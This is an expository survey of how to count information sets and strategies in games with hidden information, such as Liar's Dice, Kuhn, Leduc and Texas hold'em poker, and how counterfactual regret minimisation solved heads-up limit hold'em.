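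The convention for the last bid makes a bigger difference. Half of the 4,096 public decision points come after a bid of two 6s, where the only legal move is to call. In the rules of *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2023), a bid of two 6s ends the game at once. This halves the number of information sets to 12,288, although the players have the same choices and the game still has 147,420 endings.

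### Counting the strategies

Number the bids from 1 to 12. After a highest bid of j, the player can make any of 12 − j higher bids or call, which is 13 − j actions. There are 2ʲ⁻¹ sets of bids whose highest is j. The opening, where nobody can call yet, has 12 actions. For one face of the die, the product over all public decision points is

In two-player Liar's Dice with one six-sided die each, there are 12 possible bids, and each bid must be higher than the last. The first player opens with any bid, and after that each player either raises or challenges. For one fixed roll per player, the number of ways to choose a legal action at every possible bidding history is 12 × 12 × 11² × 10⁴ × 9⁸ × 8¹⁶ × 7³² × 6⁶⁴ × 5¹²⁸ × 4²⁵⁶ × 3⁵¹² × 2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰³.

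Raising this number to the sixth power gives about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹⁹ pure strategy profiles, where a profile is one pure strategy for each player. Each player has about 8 × 10²⁷⁰⁹ pure strategies. If duplicates are counted once, the player who opens has about 4 × 10²⁷⁵ reduced strategies and the other player has about 9 × 10⁴⁴⁵. The opener has fewer because the other player needs a plan for every possible opening bid.

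As in Kuhn poker, the sequence form is far smaller. The players have 24,576 decision points, and at half of them the player must call. These decision points have 49,140 actions in total. Adding one empty sequence for each player gives 49,142 sequences, which matches the size table of *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025). The sequence-form matrix has 24,571 rows and 24,571 columns, and only 147,420 of its roughly 600 million cells contain a payoff. Researchers routinely test new solvers on this game.

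The number of bids affects the game's size much more than the number of private types does, because each extra bid doubles the number of public decision points. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) uses the version with two dice each, under the name Bluff. Each player has 21 possible rolls, since the order of the dice does not matter, and the four dice in play allow 24 bids. The opening round therefore has 21 × 2²⁴ = 352,321,536 information sets, 14,336 times as many as with one die each. The extra bids account for a factor of 4,096 and the extra rolls for a factor of 3.5.

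This version has 704,643,030 actions over all its information sets, and counterfactual regret minimisation needs memory for each of them. To save memory, Lanctot and colleagues made the players forget all but the last few bids. If the players remember only the latest bid, 12,600 actions remain. Play got steadily worse as the players remembered fewer bids, because old bids are evidence about the opponent's dice. Remembering eight bids saved 85 percent of the memory and made play only very slightly worse.

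### Types from one deck

Cards dealt from a single deck are correlated because two players cannot hold the same card. This reduces the number of histories, but there are still T × D information sets because a player can hold any card at any public decision point. If M combinations of types can occur, there are M × D decision histories, and each information set contains one history for each combination that includes the player's own type.

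When two players draw one card each from a deck of T, M is T(T − 1) and each information set holds T − 1 histories. Kuhn poker has 24 decision histories, where independent draws would give 36. With 52 cards the difference is small, at 51 histories per set instead of 52. But a player's beliefs now depend on their own card, since Ann knows Bob cannot hold the card she has.

Stronger correlation between types can remove nearly all the hidden information. Dudík and Gordon (2012), in *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games*, measure the size of a three-player game called Indian poker, in which each player holds a card against their forehead and sees only the other players' cards. A player's type is the pair of cards they can see, so with eight cards there are 56 types. Independent types would allow 56³ = 175,616 combinations, but there are only 8 × 7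 × 6 = 336 ways to deal the cards. Each information set holds 6 histories, one for each card the player may have, instead of the 56² = 3,136 it would hold if types were independent.

In this game each player may bet once, and betting stops when the turn returns to the player who bet first. There are 3 public decision points before anyone bets and 3 after each of the three possible first bets, 12 in total. The players have 12 × 56 = 672 information sets with two actions at each, or 1,344 actions. Dudík and Gordon compare this with a standard diagram of the game that allows repeated cards and always runs through five turns of betting. That diagram has 62 × 8² = 3,968 actions, almost three times as many.

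### Moves that break the rule

The product rule fails when players cannot see all the moves. In Colonel Blotto, one of the test games in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, two players simultaneously divide 10 units each among 3 battlefields. The game has no chance moves, so each player has one type and the rule would give one history per information set. But the second player's only information set holds 66 histories, one for each way the first player can divide the units.

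The rule also fails when types limit what can happen in public. In trick-taking games, players can only play cards they hold, so every card they play rules out some hands. In Battleship, hits and misses likewise rule out some ship positions. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024) lists a small version in which each player hides a two-square ship on a 2 by 3 grid. The ship has seven possible positions, and the largest information set holds seven histories. A miss rules out some of the seven positions. In such games, T × D is only an upper bound on the number of information sets, because some types cannot occur with some public histories.

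### New private draws

Many games have chance moves after the deal, and these add information sets. A public draw, such as a card dealt face up, multiplies the number of public decision points, while a private draw multiplies the number of types and so also adds hidden information.

Leduc poker is a small test game with a public card. Its deck has six cards, three ranks in two suits. Each player gets one private card and there is a round of betting, then a card is dealt face up and a second round follows. With at most two raises, a betting round has 6 public decision points and 5 ways to end without a fold. The first round has 6 private cards × 6 decision points = 36 information sets. The second has 30 pairs of private and public cards × 5 ways the first round can end × 6 decision points = 900. The total is 936, as in the size table of *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic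 Online Mirror Descent*. The public card reduces the hidden information, since the opponent may hold any of five cards before it appears and any of four afterwards.

Die-roll poker, the running example used by Lanctot and colleagues, has the same two rounds of betting but a private die roll before each. A player has 6 possible private records in the first round and 36 in the second, which therefore has 36 × 5 × 6 = 1,080 information sets. Each contains 36 histories, one for each pair of rolls the opponent may have made. If the second roll were public, there would still be 1,080 sets, but each would contain 6 histories. In general, after r private draws with T outcomes each, a player has Tʳ possible private records, and in a two-player game each information set contains Tʳ histories.

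Some of this growth is unnecessary. In die-roll poker the higher total wins at the showdown, so a 1 followed by a 5 is worth as much as a 4 followed by a 2. Lanctot and colleagues let the players forget their first roll and remember only the total. The second round then has 11 private records instead of 36, and the number of actions over all information sets falls from 2,610 to 860. This gives the game imperfect recall, which usually removes the guarantees of counterfactual regret minimisation. Lanctot and colleagues proved that the guarantees hold here because the merged records have the same payoffs and the same odds, and the opponent can never tell them apart.

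In *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2014) calculated a bound on how much a player could lose by merging the 36 records into any smaller number. With eight records, the bound is smaller than the loss from always folding, and with eleven it is zero.

They also tried a version with four-sided dice in which the two players' rolls are correlated, making similar rolls more likely. A player's first roll then gives information about the opponent's first roll, so two records with the same total are no longer equivalent. Merging them now introduces error, which Kroer and Sandholm measured by the two players' combined regret, the average amount they could have gained by switching to the best fixed strategy. At the strongest correlation they tried, this regret fell to about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. Correlation can therefore affect how far a game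 can shrink even when it doesn't change the product rule's count.

### When chance decides which actions are available

Chance can also determine which actions a player has. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which some actions may be unavailable, such as taking a road that is closed. When a player reaches an information set, chance draws a non-empty set of available actions that only that player sees. An information set with a actions therefore splits into as many as 2ᵃ − 1 information sets, or 7 for three actions and 4,095 for the opening bid in Liar's Dice, and a strategy must specify what to do at each one.

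The splits multiply along the tree because a player with perfect recall also remembers earlier menus. If every menu is possible in Kuhn poker, each of Ann's three opening information sets splits into 3. After she checks and Bob bets, she remembers which of the 2 menus containing a check she was given, and she sees one of 3 new menus. Ann then has 9 + 18 = 27 information sets instead of 6. In a game where one player makes d decisions in a row with a actions each, the last decision alone adds (a × 2ᵃ⁻¹)ᵈ sequences instead of aᵈ. With three actions and two decisions, this is 144 instead of 9.

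Schwarz and colleagues prove that if chance draws all the menus independently and the menus do not affect the payoffs, a player can forget past menus without changing their expected payoff against any opponent. At each information set and for each current menu, the player averages the choices they would have made after different past menus, weighted by how likely each past is. Ann then needs only 18 information sets. With random menus at every decision, Liar's Dice would have 294,912 information sets, or 12 times as many as before.

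A player who accepts a close approximation can avoid even the factor of 2ᵃ. The player stores one positive weight for each action in the original game and chooses among the available actions in proportion to their weights. Schwarz and colleagues prove that, for any strategy, some set of weights approximates its overall frequencies of play as closely as desired. There are only as many weights as there are numbers in a strategy for the game without random menus.

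The value of a game can depend on when players learn which actions are available to them. In an example from the paper, a defender picks heads or tails, and an attacker, who does not see the choice, picks heads or tails twice. The attacker loses 1 if either pick matches the defender's and wins 1 otherwise, so the attacker wants to pick the same side twice. Suppose tails is unavailable half the time at the second pick. An attacker who learns this only at the second pick may start with tails and then have to pick heads, which always loses. The defender wins 1/3 on average. An attacker who knows in advance can pick tails twice when tails is available and heads twice otherwise, which lowers the defender's average to 0.

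All these savings rely on independent menus. Schwarz and colleagues cite their own earlier proof that when different players' menus are correlated, even some one-move zero-sum games have no approximate equilibrium that can be described in a number of bits polynomial in the size of the original game. This lower bound applies to the length in bits, so it does not rule out a short list of real numbers with very many digits.

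## Limit Texas hold'em: counted round by round, then solved

Leduc poker has one public card and 936 information sets. Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, has five public cards, four rounds of betting and a full deck. Its smallest competitive version, heads-up limit hold'em, has two players and fixed bet sizes. Its size can be calculated with a few multiplications. In 2015, it became the first nontrivial, competitively played game with hidden information to be essentially solved.

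### Cards times betting sequences

Each hand starts with two forced bets, a small blind from the dealer and a big blind of twice that size from the opponent. Each player gets two private cards, and then the first round of betting begins, called the preflop. Three public cards are dealt (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two cards and the five public cards wins the pot.

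Bets are one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two. Each round allows at most four bets, and the big blind counts as the first bet of the first round. A player can therefore lose at most 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 24 big blinds in a hand.

Each betting round from the flop on has 10 public decision points: the opening decision, the reply to a check, and the replies to a first, second, third and fourth bet, counted once for rounds that open with a bet and once for rounds that open with a check. Nine betting sequences end without a fold, and eight end in a fold. The preflop round has 8 decision points and 7 sequences that end without a fold, because it starts with one bet already made. The players always have enough money for every bet the rules allow, so the betting in one round doesn't restrict the betting in the next, and the numbers of sequences multiply across rounds.

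| Round | Cards one player can have seen | Cards dealt to both players | Public decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 1,326 | 1,624,350 | 8 |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 28,094,757,600 | 7 × 10 = 70 |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 1,264,264,092,000 | 7 × 9 × 10 = 630 |
| River | 56,189,515,200 | 55,627,620,048,000 | 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670 |

The second column comes from the deck. There are 1,326 ways to draw two cards from 52, then 19,600 flops from the other 50, 47 turn cards and 46 river cards. The third column adds the opponent's two cards, and both card columns include the public cards. The cards never affect which bets are legal, so the product rule from Liar's Dice applies within each round. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, adds up the four products for the two players' information sets:

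|I| = 1,326 × 8 + 25,989,600 × 70 + 1,221,511,200 × 630 + 56,189,515,200 × 5,670 = 319,365,922,522,608

The same sum with the third column gives the decision histories:

1,624,350 × 8 + 28,094,757,600 × 70 + 1,264,264,092,000 × 630 + 55,627,620,048,000 × 5,670 ≈ 3.162 × 10¹⁷

On the river a player has seen seven cards, so the opponent holds two of the other 45, and each information set contains 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 histories, one for each possible pair. The sets are larger in earlier rounds (1,225 histories each before the flop), but 99.8 percent of information sets are on the river, so the average is 990.1 histories per set.

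Some older papers, including *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues), give the size as 9.17 × 10¹⁷, which matches a count of all the nodes in the tree. The decision histories and endings total about 8.5 × 10¹⁷. Most of the remaining nodes are other endings, in which a player folds without facing a bet. Johanson leaves these out because checking is never worse than folding. Both counts give the same number of information sets.

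### Merging hands that differ only in their suits

Poker does not rank the suits, so before the flop the ace and king of hearts are worth as much as the ace and king of spades. The 1,326 starting hands therefore fall into 169 kinds: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit, and the same 78 combinations in different suits.

After the flop, a player can't ignore suits, because five cards of one suit make a flush. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues give the example of the two of hearts and the two of spades, which are equivalent until a three of spades appears. Two records are equivalent if a single relabelling of the suits, applied to every card the player has seen, turns one into the other. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 relabellings, so up to 24 records merge into one. On the river, an average of about 23 records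 merge into one, because some relabellings leave a hand unchanged.

| Round | Cards one player can have seen | After merging | Information sets after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 1,326 | 169 | 1,352 |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 1,286,792 | 9.008 × 10⁷ |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 55,190,538 | 3.477 × 10¹⁰ |
| River | 56,189,515,200 | 2,428,287,420 | 1.377 × 10¹³ |

Merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits reduces the total to 1.380 × 10¹³ information sets. Players can still play optimally after the merger, because at least one optimal strategy treats equivalent hands alike. Swapping the suits in any optimal strategy gives another optimal strategy, since the deck and the payoffs stay the same. A player who picks one of the 24 versions at random before each hand therefore still guarantees the value of the game. By Kuhn's theorem, some behaviour strategy plays the same way, and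 it treats equivalent hands alike.

Leduc poker shows the same effect on a small scale. It has no flushes, so only ranks matter. There are 3 possible private ranks instead of 6 private cards, and 9 possible pairs of private and public ranks instead of 30 pairs of cards. This reduces the number of information sets from 936 to 3 × 6 + 9 × 5 × 6 = 288, the number given in some papers.

### From a count to an amount of memory

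The ten decision points of a round after the flop have 26 actions in total, an average of 2.6 each. Johanson counts 3.589 × 10¹³ actions in the whole merged game, and a behaviour strategy needs a probability for each one. At one byte per probability, the strategy alone takes up 33 terabytes.

The standard method for computing such a strategy keeps two numbers for each action. At eight bytes per number, this takes 523 terabytes of 2⁴⁰ bytes each, or 574 decimal terabytes. In 2013 Johanson considered an exact computation out of reach of ordinary hardware, though eventually conceivable.

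Any method that worked with pure strategies would need far more memory. Each round after the flop has 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 combinations of actions for each kind of hand and each way the earlier betting can go. These counts multiply together, so the number of pure strategy profiles in the whole merged game has about 5.6 trillion digits.

Linear programming on sequences avoids that explosion, but it still runs out of memory long before this size. The memory that efficient linear-programming methods need grows with the square of the number of information sets, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). In 2005 Gilpin and Sandholm used linear programming to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a test game invented by researchers, which has 3.94 million information sets after merging. Limit hold'em has about 3.5 million times as many.

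### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Zinkevich and colleagues introduced a different method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in 2007. It starts with arbitrary strategies for both players, usually uniform ones, and improves them over many passes through the game.

A player's regret for an action at an information set is how much more they would have won, in total over all passes so far, by always taking that action there than by playing as they did. Under a rule called regret matching, the player next chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly among all actions.

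In Kuhn poker, suppose both players start with uniform strategies and Bob holds the queen facing a bet. Ann has either the jack or the king. Each of these two histories has weight 1/12, which is 1/6 for the deal times 1/2 for Ann's bet. Folding loses $1 in both, for a weighted total of −1/6. Calling wins $2 against the jack and loses $2 against the king, for a total of 0. Bob's even mixture is worth −1/12, so his regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. On the next pass he always calls.

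The weight of 1/12 includes the probabilities of chance's and Ann's moves, but not Bob's. CFR is called "counterfactual" because it values each information set as if the player had tried to get there. A player who has stopped making a move therefore still learns what would have happened after it, and can start making it again.

One pass over the whole game has four steps.

1. Go down the tree from the root and multiply the current probabilities along each branch, which gives the chance of reaching every history.
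2. Come back up from the endings and work out, for every information set, the value of each action and the value of the current strategy, with the weights just described.
3. Add the difference between the two values to the action's running total of regret.
4. Use regret matching to set the next strategy, and add the current one to a running average, weighted by how likely the player's own choices made it to reach that information set.

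The solution is the average strategy, because the strategies at each iteration can cycle. Bob may keep switching between calling and folding with the queen for as long as the method runs, while his average approaches calling one time in three, as Kuhn found. If both players have an average regret below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε a game by deviating from the pair of average strategies.

A player's regret over the whole game compares their results with those of every pure strategy, and in hold'em nobody could keep a total for each. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this overall regret is never larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. It is therefore enough to make each of those small, which takes only the running totals for the actions available there. After T passes, a player's average regret is at most

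Δ × |I| × √A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the best and the worst payoff, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. The number of pure strategies does not appear in the bound or in the memory.

### Solving a smaller game instead

Researchers did not have the hundreds of terabytes needed to solve the full game, so they spent years shrinking it by merging hands that were similar but not equivalent. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands by strength into ten groups per round, which left 57 million information sets. They sampled deals at random on each pass instead of going through them all. After two billion passes, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the best opponent within the smaller game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the resulting strategy.

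That figure is a poor guide to real hold'em, where an opponent can distinguish hands that the smaller game treats as the same. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent who does best against it. Poker researchers measure it in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g, and strong professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

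Computing a strategy's exploitability requires finding the best reply to it in the full game. Johanson and colleagues estimated that a direct pass through the game tree would take ten years at three billion histories a second. They instead went through the public histories, handling all of a player's possible hands together at each one. At a showdown, they sorted the hands by strength and made a single sweep through the list instead of comparing every hand of one player with every hand of the other. They then corrected for pairs of hands that share a card. They also treated flops that differ only by a swap of suits as the same, which reduces 22,100 flops to 1,755. The whole computation took 76 processor-days, or about a day on 72 processors.

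The results, published in 2011, showed that seven programs from the previous year's Annual Computer Poker Competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422 mbb/g, although several of them had finished almost level in play. As the method kept improving a strategy in the smaller game, the strategy's exploitability in the real game could first fall and then slowly rise, much as a statistical model can overfit its training data. Finer groupings reduced exploitability fairly consistently, and by 2012 the best program had an exploitability of 37 mbb/g.

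### The 2015 solution

Michael Bowling, Neil Burch and Michael Johanson of the University of Alberta solved the full game with Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer who had devised CFR+, a variant of the method. They announced the result in *Science* in January 2015 and named the program Cepheus.

CFR+ resets any negative regret total to zero. In the Kuhn example, if both players update at the same time, Bob's total regret for folding is −5/12 after two passes under the original rule, and he doesn't fold again until later passes raise it above zero. Under CFR+ the total is 0, so he starts folding as soon as folding does better than his current strategy. CFR+ also updates the players in turn, so the second responds to the first one's new strategy. It gives later passes more weight in the average and goes through every deal instead of sampling.

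*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) compares CFR and CFR+ on random zero-sum games with 1,000 strategies per player. CFR+ reached an exploitability of 0.0001 after 331 passes, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000. The paper also proves that CFR+ has the same kind of worst-case bound as CFR, so the bound does not explain the difference in speed.

Memory was the other obstacle. With four-byte numbers, CFR needs 262 terabytes for limit hold'em, half of it for the average strategy. In experiments with CFR+, the current strategy came close to equilibrium faster than the average did, so the team used it as their solution and did not need to store the average. They rounded the regrets to integers and sorted the cards so that similar hands sat next to each other. They then predicted each value from earlier ones and stored only the prediction errors,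 in compressed form. This shrank the data about thirteenfold, and the files took up 10.9 terabytes.

The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. One machine handled the preflop and flop betting, and the other 199 shared the 110,565 subgames that follow, one for each combination of 63 betting sequences and 1,755 kinds of flop. Each pass took about an hour, and all 1,579 passes took 68.5 days, or 900 core-years.

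The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. The value of the game to the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, which proves that the dealer has the advantage, as players had long believed.

These figures come from computing a best reply exactly, and the general theorem could not have provided them. With 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets and 1,579 passes, its bound for CFR+ is about 6 × 10¹³ big blinds a hand, although no player can lose more than 24. Like most worst-case bounds in this field, it guarantees that the method eventually works, but finding out when it has worked requires measurement.

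"Solved" usually has a stricter meaning. Victor Allis, who solved Connect Four, called a game weakly solved if someone has found strategies that guarantee both players the game's value from the starting position. Bowling and colleagues claim only that hold'em is "essentially weakly solved", meaning that a lifetime of play could not reveal the remaining error. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, and always makes the best reply. One hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard error of 5 / √61,000,000, or 0.64 mbb. At the usual 95 percent confidence (1.64 standard errors), the player could distinguish an edge from luck only if it exceeded about 1 mbb/g.

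Allis's strongest category, which requires the right play from every legal position, has no clear meaning here, because the value of a position in the middle of a hand depends on how the opponent plays the cards they might hold.

The solution confirmed some of strong players' advice and contradicted some of it. As the dealer, Cepheus almost never opens with a call (0.06 percent of the time). It also almost never makes the last allowed raise before the flop, even with two aces, although some strong players do this with many hands. As the non-dealer, it folds fewer hands to a raise than most people would.

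An optimal strategy is not designed to punish mistakes, so a 2009 program with an exploitability of 441 mbb/g lost only 19 mbb/g to Cepheus. People who played Cepheus on the university's website lost more, about 170 mbb/g over 3.6 million hands, and the best fifth of the regular players lost 87 mbb/g.

### Work since 2015

The proof that CFR+ converges had a gap. It relied on the standard link between low regret and low exploitability, which assumes that both players update at the same time. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm found a sequence of alternating updates in which neither player has any regret but the average strategies are highly exploitable. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repairs the proof by adding a term for how much each update improves a player's strategy. It shows that CFR and CFR+ always improve the strategy, which restores the original bound. The gap did not affect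 the solution of hold'em, because the team had measured its error directly.

Alternation often speeds up CFR+ by a factor of ten to a hundred, but the reason is still unclear. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) used a family of two-by-two games to test a common explanation, that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a good prediction of the opponent's next move. They gave a predictive method the same information as the alternating method. The predictive method used the information once and then discarded it, while the alternating method added it to the regret totals. The predictive method's error was typically about 29 times larger. Three other explanations also failed in tests on 47 matrix games and three small games with hidden information, including Kuhn and Leduc poker.

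Theory also doesn't guarantee that the current strategy will work as well in other games as it did for Cepheus in hold'em, where no averaging was needed. Li and Huang cite results showing that regret matching with totals kept from falling below zero can cycle, with only the averages converging.

In 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* still described limit hold'em as the largest solved game with hidden information among those people play. Work since then has mostly made each pass faster. Only the numbers change between passes, while the tree and the order of the operations stay the same, so the program in Li and Huang's *GPU-CFR* (2026) works out the whole sequence of operations in advance and replays it on a graphics processor. On eight test games, it ran 30 to 80 times faster than the best earlier program for such processors. Most of the gain comes from how it lays out the game,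 since the same layout also beat the earlier program when run on eight ordinary processor threads.

This approach does not carry over directly to a game as large as limit hold'em, because it stores the whole tree, at about 570 bytes a node. Limit hold'em has 8.5 × 10¹⁷ decision histories and endings, so its tree would take nearly 500 million terabytes, and merging the suits would reduce that by a factor of at most 24. Cepheus needed only 10.9 terabytes because it stored numbers for information sets and regenerated the tree from the rules.

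Another approach replaces the table of regrets with a neural network, which has to estimate regrets it has never computed. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* trains such networks using newer variants of CFR and finds that they converge faster than earlier neural versions on most of the eight test games. Because the network only approximates the table's totals, researchers again have to measure exploitability to judge the result, which is far easier in small games than in large ones.

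## No-limit Texas hold'em: counting when bets vary in size

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has the same cards and the same four betting rounds as the limit game, but the players choose how much to bet. A bet can be any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to the player's stack, which is all the money they have left. This change increases the number of information sets from about 3 × 10¹⁴ to as many as 6 × 10¹⁶¹, and the method used to count the limit game no longer works.

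### Why the round-by-round product fails

In limit hold'em, every way of finishing a betting round without a fold leads to the same ten decision points in the next round, so the counts multiply. In no-limit, the money players bet in earlier rounds limits what they can bet later. Two players who have put in most of their stacks have few bets left to choose from, and two players who are all in have no more decisions. The number of decision points in a round therefore depends on the betting in every earlier round. Listing all the earlier betting sequences is infeasible in a large game, since about 10¹³⁸ of them lead to the last round in the biggest competition version.

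In 2013 Johanson found a way to count the decision points without listing them. A player's legal actions depend on only three things: the money the player has left, the size of the bet they face, and whether this is the first action of the round. (A check or call ends the round unless it is the first action.) If two histories in the same round match on all three, the same betting can follow both. To count the decision points, it is therefore enough to know how many histories reach each combination, or configuration.

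The program starts with one way to reach the start of the game. If there are n ways to reach a configuration, it adds n to the count of every configuration that a legal action leads to. It visits first actions before later ones, then larger stacks before smaller ones, then smaller bets before larger ones. Every action leads to a configuration later in this order, so one pass is enough.

### A five-dollar stack

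Suppose Ann and Bob have $5 each, the blinds are $1 and $2, and there are only two betting rounds. A bet or raise must be at least $2 and at least as large as the previous one, but a player may always bet everything they have left. Ann has the small blind and moves first, with $4 left and $1 to call.

| Money left | Bet faced | First action? | Ways to reach it | Legal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
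| $4 | $1 | Yes | 1 | Fold, call, raise by $2 or $3 |
| $3 | $0 | No | 1 | Check, bet $2 or $3 |
| $3 | $2 | No | 2 | Fold, call, raise by $1 (all in) |
| $3 | $3 | No | 2 | Fold, call |
| $1 | $1 | No | 2 | Fold, call |

Play can reach the third row in two ways. Ann can raise by $2 at once, or she can call and Bob can then bet $2. The round has 8 decision points.

Seven betting sequences end the round without a fold. One leaves each player $3 and leads to 8 decision points in the second round. Two leave each player $1 and lead to 4 each, and the other four leave nothing to bet. The second round has 8 + 2 × 4 = 16 decision points. The program computes this by starting the second round with one way to have $3 left and two ways to have $1 left.

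The last step is to multiply each round's betting count by the number of card combinations a player could see in that round. With the hold'em deal, this game has 1,326 × 8 + 25,989,600 × 16 = 415,844,208 information sets.

In this example, 12 configurations represent only 24 decision points, but in the largest competition game, about 400 million configurations per round represent 10¹⁵¹. Johanson's program needs one counter for each configuration and reuses the counters in every round. The counts soon exceed what a 64-bit integer can hold, so the program uses integers of unlimited length, which take up six gigabytes at the start.

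### The three competition games

The Annual Computer Poker Competition introduced no-limit hold'em in 2007 and changed the stakes twice. Johanson counted all three versions.

| Measure | 2007–2008 | 2009 | From 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinds | $1 and $2 | $1 and $2 | $50 and $100 |
| Stack | $1,000 (500 big blinds) | $400 (200 big blinds) | $20,000 (200 big blinds) |
| Public decision points, betting only | 1.3 × 10⁶² | 2.5 × 10³⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵¹ |
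| Decision histories | 7.2 × 10⁷⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁵¹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ |
| Information sets | 7.2 × 10⁷² | 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ |
| Information sets after merging suits | 3.1 × 10⁷¹ | 6.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ |
| Time to count | 47 seconds | 32 seconds | Nearly two days |

An earlier estimate of 10⁷¹ histories for the first game was too low by a factor of about 70,000. The first betting round of that game alone has more betting sequences than all of limit hold'em has histories.

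The last two games have the same stacks when measured in blinds, so a player would hardly notice the difference. But the 2010 game has 50 times as many dollars in each stack, so bets can vary in steps 50 times finer relative to the blinds. The first player can open with 397 different raises in the 2009 game and 19,801 in the 2010 game. Since raises can follow raises over four rounds, the 2010 game has about 5 × 10¹¹³ times as many information sets. Similarly, doubling the blinds and stacks in the five-dollar game, to blinds of $2 and $4 and stacks of $10, raises the number of decision points from 24 to 40.

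The cards contribute comparatively little to the game's size. A player can have seen 5.6 × 10¹⁰ combinations of cards by the last round, and the betting multiplies that number by about 10¹⁵¹. Merging suits therefore makes little difference here, though it helped a lot in limit hold'em.

Although a player can have thousands of possible bets, the average decision point has only about three actions. Every decision offers a check or call, and almost every one offers a fold. Each bet or raise leads to exactly one further decision, so the whole tree has about one bet or raise per decision.

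### What a count of 10¹⁶¹ implies

Counterfactual regret minimisation normally stores two numbers per action. For the 2010 game, these would take up 1.1 × 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory, where a yottabyte is about a trillion terabytes. Even the 2009 game would need 2.4 × 10²⁴ yottabytes. These sizes rule out any method that stores something for every information set. Michael Bowling, who led the work on the limit result, predicted in an Inside Science article at the time that no-limit hold'em would probably never be solved.

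A good strategy could still be much shorter than the game. Johanson doubts that a player gains much by distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stacks are $20,000. Someone who had solved the 2009 game could multiply every bet by 50 and have a sensible plan for much of the 2010 game, although the 2010 game is 10¹¹³ times larger. A player who uses only a few bet sizes also doesn't need to plan for what would follow their own other possible bets. But the player still has to respond to every bet the opponent may make, which is difficult with a short strategy.

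### Grouping the bets

*Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes the standard approach at the time. Researchers built a smaller game that resembled the real one, computed a near-equilibrium of the smaller game, and translated the result back. They made the game smaller by grouping similar hands, as in limit hold'em, and by allowing only a few bet sizes.

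Restricting the bet sizes greatly reduces the count. Suppose players can only fold, check or call, bet the size of the pot, or go all in. With stacks of 200 big blinds, pot-sized raises take each player's total from 1 blind to 3, 9, 27 and 81, and the next raise is all in. Johanson's method gives 20, 100, 340 and 900 decision points in the four rounds, or 1,360 in total, compared with 6,378 in limit hold'em. After merging suits, this game has 2.2 × 10¹² information sets, about a sixth as many as limit hold'em. The 2009 and 2010 games become identical under this restriction, because pot-sized bets scale with the blinds, whatever their dollar value.

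*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) describes a program that has three fixed options (fold, check or call, and all in) and learns a continuous distribution over bet sizes, measured as fractions of the pot. The distribution starts with five peaks between a third of the pot and three times the pot, each larger than the one before by the same ratio. The program rounds each bet it draws to the nearest legal amount.

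A real opponent can make bets that the smaller game lacks, so the program has to treat them as bets that it knows. Let the pot be 1, let the opponent's bet be x, and let A and B be the nearest smaller and larger bets in the small game. Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried proposed treating x as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. This gives 1 at x = A and 0 at x = B, and it changes smoothly in between. If A is the pot and B is an all-in bet of 99 pots, a bet of 50 pots counts as A only 2 percent of the time. Splitting the probability by plain distance would treat this huge bet as a pot-sized one half the time, and a clever opponent could take advantage of that.

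The formula loses less to a best response than earlier rules do in small games such as Kuhn and Leduc poker. But Sandholm wrote in 2015 that the best no-limit programs were still highly exploitable by clever bet sizing because they had to translate bets.

Allowing more bets does not always help. A strategy for a smaller game is computed as if the opponent also stays within that game, and a strategy from a finer game can do worse in the real game than one from a coarser game. In practice, finer groupings have usually helped, as they did in limit hold'em.

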